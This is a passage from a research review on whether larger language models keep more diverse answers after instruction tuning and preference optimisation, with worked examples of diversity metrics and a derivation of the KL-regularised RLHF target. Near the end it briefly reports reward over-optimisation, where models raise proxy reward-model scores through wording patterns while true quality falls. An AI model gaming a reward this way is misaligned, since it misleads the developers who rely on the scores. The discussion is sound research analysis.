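# Does Increasing Model Size Restore Diverse and Exploratory Reasoning After Instruction Tuning?

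## What do instruction tuning and preference optimisation change, and why might model size matter?

Developers build a large language model, a program that continues text, in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any passage, but given a question it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, which produces a tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. This second stage makes the model far more useful, but it usually also makes the model's answers to any one prompt more alike. Much of the literature calls this narrowing "mode collapse".

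Larger models do most things better than smaller ones, so they might also keep more of their variety through tuning. The base-to-tuned gap is the difference, on some measure of variety, between a base model and the tuned model made from it. With the tuning recipe held fixed, size restores some of the lost variety if this gap shrinks as models grow, but not if it stays the same or widens.

### From parameters to an answer

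A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, a little at a time, to make its predictions fit the training text better. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion.

In the standard set-up, described in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026), the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

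Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Two runs on the same prompt can differ at an early token and go on to produce very different text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at temperature 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. At temperatures close to zero, the software draws the most likely token almost every time.

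We can picture variety by counting the plausible next words at each point in a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) call this number the branching factor in *LLM Probability Concentration*, and report that tuning cuts it by a factor of two to five.

### What each kind of training does

A base model has read [many authors], so to speak, and its samples wander among them.

A base model's training text comes from many writers, and the prompt alone seldom determines which of them to imitate. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tests this by comparing base models with their tuned counterparts on Reddit conversations. In every pair, the base model's continuations varied more in both wording and meaning.

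Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts paired with desired answers. Training computes the loss only on the answer, and at each position the target assigns all probability to the token in the example and none to other tokens that would have served as well. According to Klypa and Cherednichenko, SFT reduces variety because the model fits the common patterns in a small, curated dataset and neglects the rare ones, and because it forgets part of what it learned in pretraining.

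Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing a model's answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed crowdworkers two possible answers at each turn of a conversation and had them choose one. A second model, the reward model, learns from such choices to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

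Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, making the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. Unlike RLHF, it does not use a reward model. Both methods are forms of preference optimisation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

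Developers now often run several of these methods in a row, which makes it hard to tell which one reduces the variety of answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined each stage separately using the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7B models on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the "Think" line, whose SFT data came from two teacher models, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4 per cent, and RLVR restored 4 per cent. In the "Instruct" line, which used more mixed data, the same three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93 per cent of the variety.

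In two earlier OLMo models, however, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced diversity much more than SFT did, and that RLVR had little effect. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain much of the difference in which stage reduces diversity most. This seems plausible, but their comparison is confounded because the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT model, so it inherited a collapse in diversity and partly recovered from it. SFT can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that SFT can move either kind towards the target. Two models of different sizes that were tuned on different data can therefore differ in diversity for reasons unrelated to size.

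### The same few jokes

Anyone can look for narrowing by asking a chatbot for a joke in ten new conversations. Klypa and Cherednichenko list ten answers to such a request from a model after SFT, and only five are distinct.

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. Removing exact duplicates left 348 jokes. Removing opening remarks and differences of layout left 128, many of which were the same pun in slightly different words. Just 25 jokes accounted for about 90 per cent of the collection, and four of those made up about half. A joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times.

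The measured variety also depends heavily on what one counts as different. The responses included 348 distinct strings of text but far fewer distinct jokes. ChatGPT's jokes were clearly repetitive, but the experiment does not establish that tuning made them so because it had no base model for comparison.

### How people noticed

Users with access to both base and tuned models compared them. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who writes as janus, published by the AI company Conjecture in November 2022, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model kept returning nearly the same paragraph about there being no one answer, with many individual tokens at a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight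 lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

Readers suggested turning up the temperature. At 1.4 this made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became gibberish. Part of the difficulty is that a very likely word can remain very likely at higher temperatures. If one word has a probability of 99 per cent and its two alternatives have 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the first word with about 89 per cent. In a real vocabulary, thousands of nonsensical tokens also gain probability along with the sensible alternatives.

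The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF, and for months janus discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from elsewhere in Conjecture, added that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and that the fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

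Commenters were not persuaded that this ruled out RLHF as a cause. One pointed out that a model can have many likely options for each word and still reach the same outcome every time. The example came from an anecdote that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had told janus about a model that was trained too hard for positive sentiment and steered every prompt towards a wedding party. The text leading up to the wedding might vary a good deal, so measuring the spread of next-word probabilities would miss the problem.

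In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) studied the question in a controlled experiment. They described the loss of variety as a well-known anecdotal observation and measured it after each tuning step, separating variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently, which may be why the forum debate had made little progress. Their released models include a set built on Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, with SFT and DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Because this set covers only one model size, comparing its models can show which tuning step reduces variety, but not whether a larger model would have lost less.

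Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, found that mode collapse increased across successive versions of GPT-3 in a sample of 4,374 stories. These versions differ in their tuning, so this is not a test of size either.

### Why size might help, and why it might not

A larger model might stay more diverse after tuning. Its base version has learned more jokes, proofs and ways to open a story, so more should be left if tuning removes some of them. It may also have room to learn the new behaviour without overwriting the old.

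Early work at Anthropic gives this some support. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions to make a model helpful, honest and harmless brought greater benefits as model size increased, and did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of various sizes and tested them on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. Small models got worse after tuning, which the paper calls an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples, except on the trivia test TriviaQA. With worked examples, they did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who studied only small models could extrapolate to the wrong conclusion.

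This result shows that large models kept their accuracy through RLHF. The tests could not have detected a loss of variety, because they reward the right answer, and a model can keep giving that answer after losing every alternative to it. Concentrating probability on the best option may even raise the score.

Bai and colleagues explain their result by citing earlier research in which larger models fine-tuned more effectively and were much less prone to forgetting. Less forgetting should help preserve variety, since forgetting is one of the two causes that Klypa and Cherednichenko give for its loss, but more effective fine-tuning could well reduce it. Suppose a reward model scores one joke slightly above all the others. Because it scores each answer separately, with no credit for differing from the last one, a model gets the most reward by producing that joke every time. A larger model can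 fit this target more exactly than a small one, which may still produce other jokes. The penalty for drifting from the base model counteracts this, to a degree that depends on how heavily the developers weight it.

Some evidence already suggests that increasing model size does not restore diversity after tuning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares released base models with their official tuned versions at several sizes by having them write stories that begin "Once upon a time". The larger tuned models generally produced less varied stories, though variety stayed roughly level across sizes when Llama models were asked for several stories at once. This is a single creative task, and developers may tune models of different sizes differently, so the drop could come from the tuning data as easily as from model size.

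## What would show that size restores diversity?

A test of whether size restores diversity needs at least four models: a small base model, a large base model, and the tuned version of each. Researchers would tune both sizes with the same data and methods, then draw the same number of answers from each of the four models, using the same prompts and temperature. Without the large base model, nobody could tell whether the large tuned model kept more of its diversity through tuning or just had more to begin with.

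### A worked example

Suppose researchers draw ten answers to each of many prompts and count how many are different. These invented results are averages per prompt.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, base model | 6 | 8 |
| Different answers, tuned model | 3 | 4 |
| Base-to-tuned gap | 3 | 4 |
| Share retained | 50% | 50% |

The tuned model's count rises from 3 to 4, so the larger tuned model gives more varied answers. This number matters most to someone choosing a chatbot for brainstorming. But it does not show that the larger model lost less variety to tuning, because its base model was also more varied. The gap between the base and tuned models widens from 3 to 4, so tuning removed more answers from the larger model, which is evidence against restoration. The share retained stays at 50 per cent, which supports a different claim, that tuning removed the same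 proportion of the variety at both sizes.

If the large tuned model had given 6 different answers, the gap would have shrunk to 2 and the share retained would have risen to 75 per cent, which would count as restoration. But the gap can also shrink merely because the larger base model is less varied than the smaller one. Suppose the large base model gave only 5 different answers and its tuned version gave 3. The gap would again shrink to 2, and the share retained would rise to 60 per cent, but the large tuned model would be no more varied than the small tuned one.

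The units matter too. Many studies report entropy, which measures on a logarithmic scale how evenly answers spread over the possibilities. When all the different answers are equally common, entropy is the logarithm of their number, so the difference between two entropies is the logarithm of a ratio. In the example, ln 6 − ln 3 and ln 8 − ln 4 both equal 0.69. The gap widens when measured as a count but stays the same when measured as entropy, because the entropy gap depends on the share of answers retained, which is half in both cases.

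The number of samples also limits the count, since ten samples can contain at most ten different answers, even from a base model that could produce hundreds. If the large base model is close to that limit and its tuned version is not, the count understates how much diversity the large model lost in tuning.

### How close existing studies come

The comparison of released models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* is close to this design. It covers four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, and four of Llama 3, from 1B to 70B. Another language model labelled every story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the paper reports the average entropy of these labels. As size increased, the base models' stories became more varied while the tuned models' stories became less varied. The widening gap and the decline in the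 tuned models' diversity both count against restoration, though the developers may not have used the same training recipe at every size.

Other studies make only part of the comparison. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) followed one 7B model, OLMo 2, from its base version through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Variety fell over the course of tuning, but testing a single size can't show whether the drop changes with size. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B on story writing, but did not compare a base model with a tuned one at each size.

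Their results do show why two sizes may be too few. The variety of sentence structures rose up to 7B and then declined, so a study of two sizes would have reported that variety grows or shrinks with size depending on whether it compared the 7B model with the 0.5B or the 32B model.

### Keeping the conditions equal

Sampling settings can greatly change measured diversity. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled several answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the proportion of questions for which all the answers fell into one group. This was 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 and 38 per cent at 1.5. It was 46 per cent with three answers per question and 40 per cent with ten. If a study sampled large models at a higher temperature than small ones, the temperature difference alone could make size appear to restore diversity.

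Using the same temperature for a base model and its tuned version is a compromise, because the best setting may differ between them. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's outputs would probably have been even more varied, and the measured loss of diversity after tuning would have been larger.

A test would also need to control for answer length. Khoriaty and colleagues used a measure that depends on length, so they cut all the answers to a given prompt to the same number of bytes and dropped the 111 of their 300 prompts whose answers were too short.

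Base and tuned models cannot be given quite identical prompts, because a tuned model's prompt normally goes inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends, and a base model's does not. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare text and used the template for the tuned models. Part of any gap between base and tuned models may therefore come from the format. This matters less for a question about size, provided that the format changes in the same way for small and large models and affects them about equally.

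### Counting words

All this assumes a way to tell when two answers are different. The simplest measures are based on words. A common one divides the number of different runs of one, two or three words in a set of answers by the total number of runs. This ratio tends to fall as answers get longer, because longer texts repeat themselves more. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different runs by the number expected from random draws. With U different runs among T in total, and a vocabulary of V, the score is U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

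Word-level measures of diversity can rise while answers become less varied in meaning. Here are four invented answers from a base model and four from its tuned version, all suggesting something to do on a free Saturday.

| Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|
| Go for a walk. | Take a woodland walk. |
| Go for a swim. | Stroll through some trees. |
| Go see a film. | Wander around the forest. |
| Go bake a cake. | Hike along leafy paths. |

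Word-level variety rose from 56 per cent in the base model's answers, where 9 of the 16 words are different, to 100 per cent in the tuned model's, where all 16 are. But the tuned model suggested the same activity, a walk among trees, all four times, while the base model suggested four different ones.

Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern when models wrote stories. Between the base model and the final "Think" model, the word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Guo and colleagues found it in six model families, where the tuned versions used more varied words than the base versions but wrote stories that were less varied in meaning. In the comparison across Qwen2.5 sizes, word variety rose steadily with size while variety in meaning stayed flat, so anyone who looked only at words would have concluded that larger models are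 more diverse.

Guo and colleagues collected one story for each of many prompts, so they measured how much a model's output varies from prompt to prompt. Narrowing is a loss of variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. A model could write a different story for each prompt and still repeat that story whenever it gets the same prompt.

Word-level and meaning-based measures sometimes agree. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that tuned versions of Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron gave less varied answers than the base versions on both kinds of measure. Khoriaty and colleagues also found declines on both when they compared answers of equal length. Length may partly explain why Karouzos and colleagues got a different result. They scored whole answers, and a base model that runs on and repeats itself will score badly on word-level measures.

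### Measuring meaning

Most measures of diversity in meaning start from sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in space. The model is trained so that the arrows for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average this cosine over all pairs of answers and subtract the average from 1, so a score near 0 means that nearly all the answers are alike in meaning.

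Embedding distance distinguishes different content from paraphrase better than the word-level ratio does, though far from perfectly. Khoriaty and colleagues report results on ConTest, a benchmark by Tevet and Berant in which people wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of a single continuation. With the best possible cut-off, embedding distance separated the two kinds in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 68 to 77 per cent for the word-level ratio.

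Embeddings can also place contradictory answers close together, because sentences such as "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" share a topic and most of their words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a classifier that detects whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On questions about contested values, the average embedding distance between the Think model's answers was 78 per cent lower than for the base model, yet on balance the answers contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

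*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts measures of biodiversity to turn the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers, which is easier to picture than an average distance. For n answers, researchers fill an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, counting each answer's similarity to itself as 1, and divide every entry by n. They then compute the table's n eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and behave roughly like the shares of separate kinds of answer. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

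With two answers, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity between them. The score is 2 when s is 0, about 1.75 when s is 0.5, and about 1.22 when s is 0.9. The score also depends on how often each answer appears, so 90 copies of one joke and 10 of an entirely different one score only about 1.38.

Whether a rare joke should count for more than that depends on the question. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of scores that give rare items more or less weight. For the same hundred jokes, the score is about 1.9 at order 0.1, which is sensitive to rare items, and about 1.1 at infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates. Order 0.1 is suited to testing whether a model can still produce an alternative at all, and infinite order to measuring how often users will see the same thing.

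The Vendi score is only as reliable as the similarities it is computed from. Karouzos and colleagues report a fall from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8 during tuning, which is easier to grasp than a change in average cosine. But they compute the score from the same embeddings as their distance measure, so, as they note, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Grouping answers that mean the same

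A semantic cluster is a group of sampled answers judged to mean the same thing. Researchers can count the clusters, as in the worked example. They can also report the single-cluster rate, which is the proportion of prompts whose answers all fall into one cluster, or the largest-cluster share, which is the proportion of a prompt's answers that fall into the largest cluster.

These measures can lead to different conclusions. Ten answers split nine to one form two clusters, as do ten split five to five, and neither set counts towards the single-cluster rate. But the largest-cluster share is 90 per cent for the first set and 50 per cent for the second.

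Liu found a single-cluster rate of 1.0 per cent for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 per cent for the tuned version. The rate was clearly higher after tuning, but its exact value depends on how answers are grouped. Across 790 TruthfulQA questions, the single-cluster rate for tuned output was 40 per cent with Liu's main method, which groups answers by the word pairs they share, and 79 per cent with grouping by embedding distance. Even with the same cut-off, two embedding models gave different rates, 78 and 92 per cent. A comparison between model sizes therefore has to use one grouping method throughout, and preferably show that the result holds with another.

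*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) sets a stricter standard: it groups claims only if they are equivalent, and uses embedding similarity to find pairs that might be equivalent. The standard suits factual answers, where a single word can change the claim. It is harder to apply to stories, which are almost never equivalent even when they share a plot.

None of these measures accounts for answer quality. *Know Thy Reasoner* found that wrong answers were more spread out than right ones, especially in base models, so some of the diversity that tuning removes comes from wrong answers. This is why *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts variety only among answers that pass a quality test. The four-model design works just as well with such a measure, or with pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) or calibration error (the mismatch between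 confidence and accuracy).

### What else changes with size

The most serious confound is that models of different sizes in the same family may be post-trained differently. Developers may give their large models more preference data, better examples or an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and any of these could change diversity more than size does. For instance, the two Olmo 3 lines lost very different amounts of diversity in SFT, although both had 7B parameters.

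Comparisons across families are even weaker evidence. Liu reports single-cluster rates of 5.5 per cent for a 3B Llama model, 1.0 per cent for a 7B Mistral model and 28.5 per cent for the 14B Qwen model. The rate falls and then rises with size, but the family and the recipe change at every step. Liu also compares two models of similar size after DPO, Zephyr at 4.0 per cent and Tulu 3 at 0.5 per cent, and attributes the difference to the recipe. The recipe may be the cause, but the models also started from different base models.

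Distillation is a second confound. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the small model learns both the range and the quality of those answers. The 7B Olmo 3 Think model, for instance, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If a developer distils only its small models, they may lose more variety than the large one, and the large model will seem to have resisted narrowing because of its size. Distillation during pretraining could have the opposite effect. A small base model trained on a chatbot's output may already be narrow, so tuning has less variety to remove and the small model's loss looks small.

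Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that labelled the stories in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It is therefore larger than a conventional 14B model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. Total parameters may matter more for how many alternatives a model has learned, and active parameters for how well it handles each one, but this is a guess. Studies should report both counts and avoid combining mixture-of-experts and conventional models in a single trend.

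Broad size categories can add to the confusion. *What and Whose Knowledge?* defines small models as those up to 8B, but places a 7B Gemma model in the medium group because Gemma models tend to be smaller. An 8B model from another family therefore falls in a smaller size category than the 7B Gemma.

Developers of many closed models do not publish the number of parameters. Researchers sometimes use price or benchmark scores as a stand-in for size, but newer models often score higher at the same size, so a ranking by score mixes size with better data and training. Developers also seldom give the public access to the base versions of these models, so outside researchers can measure how varied a closed model's answers are, but not how much variety it lost in tuning.

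## How does preference optimisation narrow a model, and where could size enter?

RLHF trains a model to give high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from a reference model, which has usually already been through SFT. A short derivation gives the distribution of answers this training would reach if it ran to completion. It shows how a model can lose a good answer merely because another scored slightly higher, and which parts of the process could depend on model size.

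### The target of training

Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to some prompt, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) its reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Training maximises

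Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where developers choose β to set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose we shift a sliver of probability onto answer y. The objective then changes at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability towards the answer with the higher rate would improve the objective. At the optimum the rate must therefore be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

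π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores the more common answer 0.1 higher, only because it sounds more familiar. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the more common answer by exp(0.1/0.5), or about 1.22, and its probability rises from 0.60 to about 0.65. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probability rises to about 0.92. The rise to 0.92 increases the average reward by only 0.03, but the penalty for it at β = 0.05 is just 0.01. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 0.13, so training would not go that far.

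A more balanced reference model only partly offsets the narrowing. If it gave each answer a probability of 0.5, the familiar one would still end up at about 0.88 with β = 0.05. The two would come out equal only if the reference model gave the familiar answer a probability of 0.12.

DPO has the same target distribution because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived the method from this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Both methods commonly assume that the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers of Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, set β to 0.1 for DPO, according to Liu. At that value, if the reference model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model would give A about 98 per cent of the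 time, even though only 60 per cent of annotators prefer it.

The reward model in this example has learned exactly what the annotators prefer. Liu cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2024) that KL-penalised RLHF can produce such a "preference collapse" even with a perfect reward model. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both options equal probability, the tuned model would reproduce the 60–40 split.

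*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that common settings give this target a single peak, so even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. These settings include a weak penalty, as in the example at β = 0.05, and equal rewards for all correct answers. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A proof that the reference model writes once for every hundred copies of the standard proof will stay that rare. To make the 0.6 and 0.4 answers equally likely at β = 0.05, the reward for the rarer one would have to be 0.02 higher.

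Karouzos and colleagues cite this work for the claim that KL-regularised training has a single-peaked target "by construction". This claim is slightly overstated, because the target keeps several peaks when the KL penalty is strong, or when the reference is balanced and the rewards are nearly equal.

### Why familiar answers score higher

The 0.1 bonus for familiarity in the example is invented, but there is evidence for something like it, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They found that when annotators had rated two answers equally correct, they tended to prefer the one that a base model assigned a higher probability.

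They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the reference model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one. Lowering the sampling temperature does the same to next-token probabilities. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the power is 6, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.17. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first ends at 0.92. Preference optimisation sharpens the probabilities of whole answers and makes that change part of the model, so a user cannot cleanly reverse it by raising the temperature, which acts on one token at a time.

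In this model of the bias, two answers with equal reference probabilities earn equal bonuses and remain equally likely. The earlier result of 0.88 from equal starting probabilities requires people to find one answer more familiar than its reference probability suggests. That must happen fairly often, since annotators have not read the model's training data.

### Where size can enter

The formula has no term for the number of parameters, so a larger model can produce more varied answers only if its reference model spreads probability differently, the reward model scores its answers differently, or training stops at a different distance from the target.

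Size could most obviously enter through the reference model. A larger one may be able to produce more answers, which would raise the number that remain after tuning but not necessarily the share. Suppose the reference model has thousands of equally probable answers to a prompt, and their rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.05, the formula lowers the entropy of the answers by 0.1²/(2 × 0.05²) = 2. The effective number of answers falls to e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of what it was, whether there were 5,000 answers or 50,000.

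The share retained rises if the rewards are closer together. A larger reference model may write fewer poor answers, so its rewards would vary less. Halving their standard deviation to 0.05 would raise the share retained from 14 to 61 per cent. This seems to me the most plausible way for size to restore variety, but some of the apparent benefit would come from the larger model having fewer bad answers to remove.

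A larger reward model could also help if it distinguished quality from familiarity. But if annotators prefer familiar text, a more accurate reward model could make the narrowing worse by learning that preference more closely.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Past a certain point, the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the "true" score, given by the large one, fell. Larger reward models were more resistant to this over-optimisation. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6B model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B model because it started from a better position, but it did not over-optimise more, and its true score peaked at about the same KL distance from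 the starting model. The results suggest that making the language model larger does not protect it from a flawed reward, though these models were small by present standards and the experiment measured reward rather than variety.

More recent work at ByteDance by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found similar evidence when training models of about 25B and 150B parameters. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it a score above 0.5 if it rated the new answer better. At both sizes, answers to about 90 per cent of newly collected prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference answers and had scored well because of particular patterns of wording. Rewarding such patterns encourages a model to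 write similar answers, though inflated scores do not directly measure narrowing.

How far training moves a model may matter as much as the optimum it is moving toward. Shen and colleagues saw the entropy of answers decline continuously during RLHF, so a model whose training stops early keeps more variety than one trained for longer. In their first run, test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then fell. A larger model might move further in the same number of steps because it fits the reward more easily, or less far because developers often train large models with smaller updates. The formula doesn't determine which happens, and a study that fixes only β and the number of steps doesn't control how far each model moves.

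### One size, several recipes

In the Olmo 3 lines that Karouzos and colleagues followed, models of the same size lost very different amounts of variety depending on the training recipe. By the end of tuning, the Think model retained 38 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning and the Instruct model 34 per cent. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, retained 93 per cent.

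The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Task | Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Think | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% |
| | Instruct | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
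| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Think | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% |
| | Instruct | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Think | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28% |
| | Instruct | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23% |

On GSM8K, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, but RLVR then reduced variety by more than DPO had increased it. On HumanEval, SFT caused nearly all the loss of variety in both model lines.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when a model loses variety, but not how much remains, because both lines finish at a similar level. Two lines are weak evidence for a shared lower limit, especially since the Instruct line branched off from the Think line, draws its DPO prompts largely from the same pool and uses the same reinforcement learning method.

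The RL-Zero models changed much less than Think and Instruct, which may be why they appear to avoid narrowing. On GSM8K, their first answers were right 50 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as one would expect if they had not improved. It preferred Think's and Instruct's stories about 97 per cent of the time.

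The reward also matters. RL-Zero models kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety when rewarded for following instructions and 88 per cent when rewarded for code that passed its tests. Skipping SFT and DPO is a more obvious difference between these models and the Think line than the lack of a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest dropping the penalty as one way to preserve variety, since the RL-Zero models had none, but the Think line's reinforcement learning stage had none either, and it recovered only 4 of the 66 points the line had lost by then.

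### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the variety lost in tuning consists of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how far apart a model's answers were in meaning, on average, first for all answers and then for correct ones only. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as far apart after tuning as before it.

On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Between correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70 per cent of the fall therefore remains when errors are excluded, and that part reflects real narrowing.

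In the paper's own summary, real narrowing accounts for somewhat lower shares of the fall: 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 83 per cent on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 38 per cent on the programming test MBPP and under 10 per cent on HumanEval. But the published distances for the finished Think model imply about 65 per cent on MBPP. The summary may average over more models, but the gap is large enough that the MBPP figure needs care. The HumanEval figure also needs care, because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another.

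Measuring the distance between correct answers takes at least two of them, and a weak base model produces two mainly on easier problems. If easier problems have fewer distinct solutions, the base model's correct answers will look less varied than they would over the whole test, and the comparison with the tuned model will understate any narrowing. The same selection bias would affect a comparison of sizes, because a small model gets two correct answers on fewer problems than a large one.

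### Answering without the reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning itself might make their answers converge. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the model answer directly. They measured only the final answers in both conditions.

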